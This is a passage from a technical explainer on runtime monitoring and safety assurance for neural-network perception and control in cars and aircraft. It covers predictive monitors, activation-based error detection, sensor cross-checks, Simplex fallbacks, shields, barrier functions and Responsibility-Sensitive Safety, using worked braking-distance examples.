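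The version of the car that brakes at 36 m has to stay more than 2 m from the obstacle. Suppose the forecast's error bound is 1.5 m. If the car is forecast to stop 4 m away, the forecast margin is 2 m and the worst-case margin is 0.5 m, so the monitor gives no warning. If the car is forecast to stop 3 m away, the worst-case margin is −0.5 m and the monitor gives a warning, even though the car will probably stop in time. A warning therefore means that the monitor can't rule out a violation with enough confidence.

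Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error of each forecast state and finds the worst margin within those bounds. This method can show which part of the formula is at risk, but it gives more pessimistic results and needs more calibration runs.

Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay at or above an altitude of 750 m for the next 2 s, so a warning could come at most 2 s before a violation. Training the forecasting network used 1,520 runs, calibration used 5,680 and testing used 100. The direct method's error stayed within the bound in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. Neither method cleared a run that then violated the requirement.

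A monitor that warned every time would also achieve that last result. Lindemann and colleagues don't count the safe runs that would have triggered a warning, so the experiment supports the coverage claim but doesn't show how usable the warnings are.

In a second experiment, two learned controllers steered a simulated car through a long bend, and the researchers checked two requirements for each. Coverage for the four pairs of controller and requirement was 95, 95, 98 and 92 out of 100, again with a target of 95%. In four of these 400 checks, the monitor cleared a run that later violated the requirement.

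The guarantee in these experiments applies to a forecast at one fixed moment, while a monitor in a car would make many forecasts during a drive. Even if each forecast has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right can be lower than 95%. Hoxha and colleagues therefore distinguish a bound that holds at a single randomly chosen moment of a run from a stronger one that holds at every moment, which continuous monitoring needs.

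Both guarantees are also averages over different kinds of run. If 10% of drives are in rain, a monitor could cover 99% of dry drives but only 60% of rainy ones and still average 95%.

### Missed violations and false warnings

A monitor can fail to warn, or warn when nothing is wrong. The runs used to calibrate it determine which of these errors has a guaranteed limit.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrate their monitor on failed runs to limit how many violations it misses. They simulated aircraft with uncertain characteristics in a manoeuvre where the pilot moves the rudder one way for a second and then the other. A run failed if the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity, and a warning was timely if it came at least 0.25 s before that. They built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 failed runs and a larger set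 of safe ones, and tested it on 500 runs. The share of failures without a timely warning stayed below their chosen limit.

A quarter of a second's warning would be just enough for the braking system in the example, but it gives a human pilot very little time to react. *ProbGuard* (2025) measures this interval, the "advance warning time", for violations of traffic law in a driving simulator. A stricter warning threshold should lengthen the interval but cause more false warnings.

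The rate of false warnings depends on the chosen limit for missed violations, so Feldman and colleagues plot the rate instead of giving a single figure. Their monitor classifies a forecast by its similarity to earlier safe and unsafe runs. Only one of the alternatives they tried avoided false warnings as well or better, and it compared the forecast acceleration directly with the known limit. An explicit requirement is therefore useful when engineers can write one, but the similarity-based monitor also works without one.

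*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, instead calibrates on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but it doesn't limit missed failures.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when danger is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 approaches to an obstacle is dangerous, and the monitor gives a false warning in 5% of the safe ones. It gives about 500 false warnings for every dangerous approach. If each false warning triggers emergency braking, the monitor endangers the cars behind.

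### When conditions change after calibration

These statistical limits are guaranteed only if the new runs and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. If a monitor is calibrated on dry roads, the limits are not guaranteed to hold in snow.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) widen the error bound to allow for a limited distribution shift. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.142, coverage can fall by at most 14.2 percentage points, so a bound that covers about 94% of runs under the old conditions still covers at least 80% under the new ones.

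The first test used a deliberately simple example, one simulated F-16 flight with random noise added to its altitude. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The ordinary bound fell short of the 80% target, while the widened bound reached it.

A more demanding test used five simulated drones, whose intended speed fell from 6 to 5.9 after calibration. One drone had to avoid the ground and obstacles, reach its goal, and stay in contact with an observer. The target was 70% coverage, and the widened bounds covered 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 test runs with forecasts from three different neural networks. The 69% is below the target by an amount well within chance variation. The 87% came from the least accurate network, whose larger errors led to the most cautious bounds.

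An important limitation for safety is that, with a 95% coverage target, the method gives no finite bound if the shift could be 0.05 or more, because coverage has only 5 percentage points to spare. In the drone experiments, a speed change of less than 2% produced estimated shifts of 0.08 to 0.22. The researchers could estimate these shifts because they had runs from the changed system, which a manufacturer may not have before release.

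Some versions are also too slow for a car. With five drones, the direct method took 0.045 s per run, not counting the forecast. One variant of the indirect method took 0.09 s. Another took 3.1 s, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel over 60 m.

### What a verdict guarantees

If an ordinary monitor is built correctly and receives complete samples on time, a verdict of "false" means that the signals in this run violate the formula. A predictive monitor gives a weaker verdict, with a probability attached. Both verdicts apply only to the run being monitored.

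The monitor's verdict also covers only the signals it receives. In the original collision, the camera network overestimated the gap by 5 m. A monitor that read the same estimate would find that the braking command came in time and raise no alarm. A predictive monitor that starts from the same estimate can make the same mistake, unless its calibration runs included such errors and recorded the true gap.

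## Can a monitor catch the errors of the network it relies on?

The run in which the car brakes too late violates the braking requirement with a margin of −0.1. That figure comes from the true gap, which a car on the road doesn't have. Suppose the monitor instead reads the gap from the camera network, and the network overestimates it by 5 m throughout. The same rules applied to the same drive then give a different result:

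| Time (s) | True gap (m) | Estimated gap (m) | Braking | Margin from true gap | Margin from estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 36 | 41 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 39 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 37 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 35 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 33 | 0.2 | | |
| 0.5 | 26 | 31 | 0.6 | | |

The monitor computes a margin of 0.4 and reports that the car is safe. That margin is higher than the 0.1 from the run in which the car actually braked in time. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but the estimated gap never falls below 31 m, so the requirement never applies.

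Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that conventional safety monitors often take such estimates for granted. That is reasonable for a factory robot whose laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the car, the network's estimate is what most needs checking, so the monitor needs some other evidence about the gap.

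### What a rule about the network's output can catch

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tried to get this evidence from the output. They call a confident wrong answer a silent failure, because the rest of the car gets no signal that it is wrong. Their framework, FAME, turns STL requirements into small monitoring programs. They tested it in a driving simulator on YOLOv4, a network that detects objects in camera images. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it remained there.

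The evaluation used 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare or street furniture hiding part of the pedestrian. The detector failed in 31 of the hard scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

Both rates come from small samples. For the false-alarm rate, Yang and Wang report a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.6%, which follows from the formula for failure-free driving with α = 0.025. If each scenario represents 30 seconds of driving, 3.6% would mean about four false alarms an hour. They give no interval for the detection rate, but an exact 95% interval for 29 out of 31 is 79% to 99%. The monitor could therefore miss as many as one failure in five, even in scenarios like these.

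Two of the failures the monitor caught show how it works. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In the other, the car turned into a low sun, and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor had been tracking her before the glare, so it detected that she had vanished without leaving the area. If she had first stepped into view during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier track to show that she was missing. The glare lasted about 1.5 s, and a car at 20 m/s covers the whole 30 m in that time.

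In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians, so these runs technically didn't break it. The count of 31 failures presumably relied on the simulator's record of the pedestrian's position. The 93.5% therefore mostly measures how often this detector's failures can be detected from its own output.

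Yang and Wang blame the misses on a gap in the specification and propose a new rule to close it:

G ( is_ped_truth → not is_statue_AI )

The network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this, but in a car the only source for "is_ped_truth", which records whether the object is really a pedestrian, is the network that has just labelled it "statue". The car could instead check that an object labelled "statue" does not move. This would catch the mislabelling of a walking pedestrian, but not of one waiting at the kerb.

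### Comparing the output with physics

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes four indirect ways to find perception errors. One is to use domain knowledge, as the statue rule does. The others are to compare successive outputs, compare different sensors, and observe how the network reaches its decision.

For the car, the most useful domain knowledge is the relation between speed and distance. The wheel sensors measure 20 m/s, so the gap to a stationary obstacle must shrink by 20 m each second. If the network overestimates every gap by a fifth, its estimate shrinks by 24 m each second, and the monitor can detect the difference. But if the network adds 5 m to every gap, its estimate still shrinks by 20 m each second, so no check on how the estimate changes can reveal this constant error. In the table above, the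 estimated and true gaps both fall by 2 m per sample.

The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, it chose a digit with a stated probability of at least 95%. The formula that produces these probabilities makes them add up to 1 across all the digits, with no option for "none of these".

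### Checking the image before the network uses it

Another approach is to reject images that the network was not designed or trained to handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Two of the monitors run before the network does.

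One monitor checks the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check, for example, that the runway is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and that the aircraft is banked by no more than 10 degrees. These are ordinary rules about measured quantities, so engineers can verify the monitor itself. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor can't check this because the dataset has no weather information. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, the position and attitude stayed the same, so the monitor couldn't detect that the images had changed.

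The other monitor computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and compares each with its distribution in the training images. It rejects the image if any property is extreme. If each check alone rejects 1% of ordinary images, the four together reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

A check like this could help with the low sun from the invented search, since the sun makes the image unusually bright. More elaborate versions use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. However, Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. An image that the autoencoder reconstructs well can therefore still be difficult for the camera network. If the camera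 network overestimates the gap in an ordinary image, a check of the image alone provides no grounds for rejecting it.

### Recording what the units do in training

The monitor can instead check values inside the network. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and record the values of the units in one layer, usually near the output. During operation, the monitor warns if that layer's values differ too much from the recorded ones.

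Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each unit was active or inactive. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used the range of each unit's values. These ranges form a box, which has one dimension per unit. For unit i, the limits are

mᵢ = (smallest training value) − δ and Mᵢ = (largest training value) + δ

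where δ is a small buffer. The monitor warns if any unit is outside its limits.

Suppose the camera network has two such units, δ is 0.1, and four training images give the values (1.0, 2.0), (1.4, 2.6), (2.6, 4.4) and (3.0, 5.0). The box then allows values from 0.9 to 3.1 for the first unit and from 1.9 to 5.1 for the second.

This box is rather coarse. In the training images, the two values rise together, but the box also allows a high first value with a low second one. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, group similar training values and give each group its own box. Here that produces two:

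- first unit 0.9 to 1.5, second unit 1.9 to 2.7
- first unit 2.5 to 3.1, second unit 4.3 to 5.1

The table shows what each version does with four new images.

| Values in the new image | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 2.3) | No warning | No warning |
| (2.0, 6.0) | Warning | Warning |
| (2.9, 2.2) | No warning | Warning |
| (2.0, 3.5) | No warning | Warning |

The two boxes catch the odd combination (2.9, 2.2). They also reject (2.0, 3.5), which fits the pattern of the training values but falls between the groups, so this warning may well be false. Other shapes could fit the values more closely, but Wu and colleagues chose boxes partly because they take little computation or memory to build, store and check. A monitor for 1,000 units needs only 2,000 comparisons per box.

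Later work applies boxes to object detectors. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a 2024 version that recognised unfamiliar objects well in two collections of driving images, with very little extra computation. The box monitor that Dario and colleagues use for runways records values only from correct detections, so its boxes describe how the network behaves when it is right. But the monitor records one set of values for each object the network detects, so if the network misses a pedestrian entirely, such a monitor has no values to check.

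### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An activation monitor measures how familiar an input is to the network, but the car needs a check on whether the network's estimate is correct. A 2018 experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how much familiarity and correctness can differ. Their network misread 1.19% of the handwritten digits in the validation images. The monitor flagged an image if the on/off pattern it produced in the network differed from every pattern recorded for that digit by more than a chosen number of units. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

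| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misread | Share of all misread images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

At the strictest setting, nine out of ten warnings were for digits the network had read correctly. At the most tolerant setting, warnings were more often justified, but the monitor missed 84% of the errors because their patterns were familiar. In a similar test with stop signs, the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 10% to 55% as the monitor was made more tolerant.

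A camera network might make the 5 m error because a strange vehicle produces unfamiliar values, and the monitor would warn. It might also make the error because it learned from training images with mislabelled distances. The error would then be part of the recorded behaviour, and similar images would pass without a warning.

#### What a provably robust monitor proves

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, starts from a practical problem. On a laboratory race track, small changes in light during the day caused false alarms. His solution combines the monitor with the interval analysis used to verify networks:

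1. For each training image, allow every pixel to change by up to a chosen amount Δ.
2. Compute bounds on the value that each monitored unit can take under these changes.
3. Build the box from the bounds instead of the single recorded values.

If the first unit's bounds for the last image in the example are 2.8 to 3.3, the box has to extend to at least 3.3. Every warning then proves that no training image is within Δ of the new image at every pixel.

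The theorem limits one kind of false alarm, but it doesn't establish whether the network's answer is right or guarantee a warning for an unfamiliar image. Widening a box can only make the monitor warn less often, and a box wide enough to include everything would still satisfy the theorem. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned.

In the track test, the robust version reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. Cheng reports that it detected departures from the intended conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, about as often as before, but he doesn't give the detection rates.

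### Can a monitor learn to recognise missed objects?

Engineers can also train a monitor directly on the network's errors. They need recordings in which people have marked every object, so that they know when the network missed one. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for a network that detects objects with lidar. For each frame, the monitor summarises the activity in two of the network's early and middle layers with simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum. A second, small network uses the summaries of the last four frames to estimate the chance that the detector has just missed something.

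They tested it on 6,019 frames from NuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. A detection more than 3 m from the object's true position also counted as a miss, so the 5 m error in the example would count. Of the frames tested, 918 (15.25%) were errors.

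This kind of monitor produces a score, and engineers choose the score at which it warns. The table shows four choices of that score. The last column is calculated using the numbers of frames with and without errors.

| Errors caught | Frames without errors that also trigger a warning | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
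| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

When the monitor catches 95% of the errors, it warns in almost four out of five frames. Errors are then only slightly more likely in frames with a warning (18%) than in frames overall (15%).

These are still the best results in the comparison. A version that used one frame at a time raised false alarms in 81.8% of the error-free frames when set to catch 95% of the errors. Using the detector's own confidence was worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more objects that the detector recognises with high confidence. They describe their monitor as an additional signal for a larger safety system that needs little computation, and advise against using it alone.

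Two surveys from 2025 suggest that the weak result is not unusual. Ferreira and colleagues find that published experiments use different evaluation methods and contradict each other, and they mention an earlier study in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the original papers. Researchers also have not agreed on which layer to monitor. The early box and pattern monitors used layers near the output, but Yatbaz and colleagues got better results from layers closer to the input. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. They describe only three of the 16 monitors in their overview as detecting wrong answers as such. Most of the others check for unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, so their scores may be a poor measure of how many dangerous errors they would catch.

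Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by its effect on the whole system: how many dangerous images it stops, how many it lets through, and how many safe images it rejects. They arrange their three monitors in a row, and an image must pass all of them. Because an added monitor can only reject further images, it never lets more dangerous ones through, but it may reject more safe ones.

### Measuring the gap with a second sensor

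All the evidence so far comes from the same camera. A radar or lidar measures distance differently, so it can reveal a constant 5 m error that doesn't show up in the camera's own record.

Suppose the radar is accurate to within 1 m, and the monitor warns when the camera and radar disagree by more than 2 m. If the camera overestimates the gap by 5 m, they disagree by at least 4 m, and the monitor warns. As long as there is no warning, the camera's error is at most 3 m, which is the 2 m of permitted disagreement plus the 1 m of possible radar error. Engineers can allow for those 3 m by making the vehicle brake earlier. This limit on the network's error holds regardless of how the network works, provided the radar is as accurate as they assume and both sensors measure the same object.

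If the sensors disagree, the monitor can't determine which is wrong. Using the shorter distance is the cautious choice for stopping, but it makes the car brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there.

A distance sensor can't easily replace the camera for identifying objects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser measurement doesn't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car hard to use.

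*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one network processes camera images and another processes lidar data. Each produces a list of objects with their types, sizes and distances. The monitor calculates an area around the car from its speed and steering angle, and checks that the two lists agree within that area. Limiting the check to this area avoids alarms about distant objects that don't yet matter. In the paper's example, the area would have to extend at least 31 m ahead at 20 m/s, and preferably further.

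The evaluation used a model car in a laboratory and was only qualitative, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates to compare with those of other monitors. Both lists also come from neural networks, which may have the same weakness. If neither network learned to recognise an overturned lorry, both lists will wrongly show a clear road, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

A second sensor helps more if it tends to fail in different conditions from the first. Aslam and colleagues recall a 2016 accident in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. A second camera would have faced the same lack of contrast. A lidar supplies its own light, so it would probably have been less affected, though heavy fog can impair both lidar and cameras. If two sensors tend to fail in the same conditions, multiplying their failure rates greatly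 underestimates the chance that both fail at once.

### What false alarms cost

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for a single image can be far too high for a drive. At ten decisions a second, a monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. The track results look much worse when converted in the same way:

| False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour |
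|---|---|
| 1% | 360 |
| 0.62% (Cheng's ordinary monitor) | 223 |
| 0.125% (Cheng's robust monitor) | 45 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 36 million | 1 in 1,000 hours |

False alarms tend to come in groups because successive images are similar, so 45 flagged images might come from only a few incidents. But if each incident triggers emergency braking, even a few an hour are too many. Cheng considers a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without one.

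Waiting for several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms, but these aren't independent. A reflection that confuses the monitor in one frame is probably still there in the next, so the improvement would be much smaller than if they were independent. With independent false alarms at a rate of 1%, three in a row would start at about one in a million decisions, or roughly once every 28 hours. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 s, during which the car travels another 4 m towards the obstacle.

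The acceptable rate depends on how the car responds. Yang and Wang suggest that a less serious violation might only make the car slow down and keep a greater distance. In the example, slowing by 2 m/s whenever the monitor raises a warning would make the 5 m error harmless, provided that the warning comes early enough. At 18 m/s, the car needs 5.4 m to react and 20.25 m to brake, or 25.65 m in total. If the controller still starts braking at an estimated gap of 31 m, the car stops just in time even when the true gap is only 26 m. Slowing down a few times an hour would annoy passengers, but it would be far less dangerous than making the same number of emergency stops.

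## Can a proven fallback make up for an unproven network?

Slowing down after a warning makes a collision less likely, but it does not prove that the car can still stop. Engineers can get such a proof by keeping a simple manoeuvre in reserve, such as full braking, and starting it while it is still certain to work. They then need to analyse only the manoeuvre and the rule for starting it, not the network that drives the rest of the time.

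Suppose a neural network now controls the car's speed instead of the simple braking rule, and the program that decides when to intervene receives the true gap and speed. The second assumption is unrealistic for a car that relies on a camera, and dropping it causes the most trouble.

### A condition that braking preserves

The fallback has to intervene while a collision can still be avoided, so "the gap is greater than zero" is too weak a condition for deciding when to intervene. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet, though no controller can prevent the collision. The condition has to exclude such states. It should be an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it.

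For a car at speed v, the reaction distance plus the braking distance gives a suitable condition:

gap ≥ 0.3v + v²/16

At 20 m/s the right-hand side is again 31 m. Suppose the condition holds when the car receives the order to brake. The car travels 0.3v before the brakes act, so the remaining gap is at least v²/16. In a very short time t of braking, the gap shrinks by v × t. The speed falls by 8t, so v²/16 falls by 2v × 8t ÷ 16, which is also v × t, and the gap is still at least v²/16. When the car stops, v is 0 and the inequality becomes gap ≥ 0, so the car stops at or before the obstacle.

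The other half of the proof concerns when to brake. Suppose a program checks the car every 0.1 s, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Between two checks the network may give any command, and the worst is full acceleration. From 20 m/s, the car would cover 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, at which it needs 31.8 m to stop. Braking must therefore start now unless the gap is at least 33.9 m. (This assumes that the car stops accelerating as soon as the program intervenes, although the brakes take 0.3 s to act.)

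| Speed (m/s) | Gap needed to stop (m) | Gap below which braking must start (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 69.5 |

The complete argument has three steps:

1. The car sets off with a gap that satisfies the condition.
2. If the gap at a check is at least the value in the last column, no command can break the condition before the next check, so the network stays in control.
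3. If the gap is smaller, the program orders full braking. The condition still holds at that moment, because of the previous check, so the car stops in time.

The car doesn't reverse, so if the gap is positive at one check it can't have reached zero since the last.

### Main controller, fallback and switch

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers developed it in the 1990s so that they could upgrade the control software of a running system safely. It has three parts:

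- The **main controller** does the job well but has no proof of safety. In the car this is the neural network.
- The **fallback** is a simple controller that engineers have analysed in advance. Here it is full braking.
- The **switch** decides at each check which of the two controls the car.

The switch may leave the main controller in charge only if the fallback could still keep the system safe starting from any state the system can reach before the next check, whatever the main controller commands. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states from which the fallback can do this "recoverable". According to the paper, a common way to build the switch is to shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one time step. For the car at 20 m/s, this adds 2.9 m, increasing the distance from 31 m to 33.9 m.

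The proof's only assumption about the main controller is that it can't make the car accelerate at more than 3 m/s², a limit set by the engine. The same proof therefore covers a neural network, a human driver or a program that gives random commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, and that it doesn't get harder as that controller becomes more complex. The proof would still hold if a manufacturer retrained the network every week, although retraining would invalidate any proof about the network's weights.

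The fallback needs a proof, but for many vehicles nobody can write the set of recoverable states as a short formula. The switch can instead simulate the fallback at each check, starting from the state the vehicle is about to reach. It accepts the main controller's command if the simulated manoeuvre stays safe and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still. This takes more computation during the drive, and Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise. Formulas prepared in advance are faster to check but often classify many safe states as unsafe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current designs. A check that looks one control period ahead takes very little computation, but its reliability depends on the certificate it uses.

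*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design whose fallback needs no prior proof. The fallback proposes a complete escape plan at each step, and a checker simulates it. If the plan passes, the system stores it and carries on. If it fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. The fallback can therefore be a neural network too, since a bad proposal only makes the system use an older plan. In the paper's simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided. The proof of safety now depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft instead of the fallback.

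### Shields block only the unsafe actions

The switch in the table intervenes at 33.9 m even if the network only wants to hold its speed. A switch that reads the command can be less strict. Suppose the gap is 33.4 m at 20 m/s, and the network can choose between three actions:

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Gap afterwards (m) | Gap then needed (m) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 31.4 | 31.8 | No |
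| Hold speed | 31.4 | 31.0 | Yes |
| Brake | about 31.4 | less than 31.0 | Yes |

A shield removes "accelerate" and leaves the other two. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after it and replace any unsafe action the learner chooses, leaving safe ones unchanged.

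To build a shield, engineers need a model with a finite number of states and actions. A program marks every state that violates the requirement. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Each remaining state has at least one action that cannot lead to a marked state, and the shield permits only such actions.

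An unprotected learner has to crash to learn that crashing is bad, so a shield should be most useful during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested this on learners that can't observe the full state of their surroundings. Only the shielded learners never violated the safety requirement, and they also learned faster. In another experiment, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 rounds of training. When they phased it out gradually, the learner performed as well as one that kept its shield. This is an encouraging sign of what the learner had absorbed, but the safety proof no longer applies once the shield is removed.

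Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated agent on a slippery cliff, where it may slide into lava. A program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and engineers set a threshold for the risk the shield tolerates. In a second world, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The experiment compared several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs for each. Because the shield already accounted for the adversary's worst behaviour, the agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

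A single command generates the model for this shield, and users never have to look at it. This works because the environment is a small computer game whose rules a program can read directly. Nobody can export the rules of a road like that, so engineers would still have to build an environment model by hand.

As Fisman and Sudit (2025) note in *Runtime Consultants*, shields are also limited to safety properties, which are requirements that a finite record can violate. A shield can stop the car from hitting the obstacle but can't make it reach its destination, so a car that never sets off satisfies the shield. Fisman and Sudit propose a program that recommends the next action instead of imposing it, much like a navigation system that adjusts after a missed turn. This program can also direct the car towards a goal, but it guarantees nothing if the controller ignores its advice.

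### Barrier functions change the command as little as possible

Braking and accelerating come in degrees, and passengers would prefer gentle braking early on to full braking at the last moment. A control barrier function makes this possible. It is a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the brakes act at once, so that the car needs only v²/16, or 25 m at 20 m/s. Then

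h = gap − v²/16

The filter lets h shrink, but never faster than a chosen rate α times h itself. As h approaches zero, so does the speed at which it may shrink, and h can't become negative. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − vu/8, and the rule becomes

u ≤ 8 × (αh/v − 1)

The table gives the highest acceleration the filter permits at 20 m/s, in m/s². The last column shows the Simplex switch for comparison. If the brakes acted instantly, the switch would intervene at 27.8 m.

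| Gap (m) | h (m) | α = 1 per second | α = 2 per second | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 3 (no restriction) | 3 (no restriction) | No intervention |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | 3 (no restriction) | No intervention |
| 35 | 10 | −4 | 0 | No intervention |
| 30 | 5 | −6 | −4 | No intervention |
| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

With α = 1 and a gap of 35 m, the filter passes a command of −5 m/s² unchanged. If the network outputs +1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −4 m/s², the nearest permitted value. When the filter has to adjust braking and steering together, it finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

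Hobbs and colleagues compared both methods in a simulation where the main controller always commanded full acceleration towards a wall. The barrier filters intervened more gradually than the Simplex switches and kept slightly further from the limit. They also describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can upload code over the internet to steer real robots. The operators can't verify all this code, so barrier functions prevent the robots from colliding and otherwise leave the commands unchanged.

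The hard part is finding h. For the car, it follows from school physics. For a complex vehicle, the known methods may fail, or they may greatly underestimate the safe region and so make the filter intervene when it doesn't need to.

### When the obstacle is another car

The invariant so far covers an obstacle that stands still. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, extends it to traffic. The safe distance behind another car is

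d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v₁ and v₂: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b: the least the rear car then brakes
- B: the most the front car can brake

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as it can. With v₂ = 0, a = 0, ρ = 0.3 s and b = 8 m/s², the formula gives 31 m again. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², it gives 6 m.

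The 6 m distance depends on an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. If it brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 11 m, and a car following at 6 m would hit it at a relative speed of about 5.6 m/s. An engineer could assume that the front car may stop instantly, as it might if it hit a lorry, but the following car would then have to stay 31 m back, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

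RSS instead assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits, and it assigns responsibility when they don't. The goal is for the car never to cause a collision, which is weaker than never being in one. If another car cuts in 3 m ahead, the car behind isn't at fault for the short distance, but it has to respond properly by braking until the distance is safe again. The proof doesn't establish whether the limits are right. Somebody has to choose a value for B, which takes the same kind of judgement as deciding what distance is "sufficient" in traffic law.

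### A fallback with a record: the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the aircraft automatically rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

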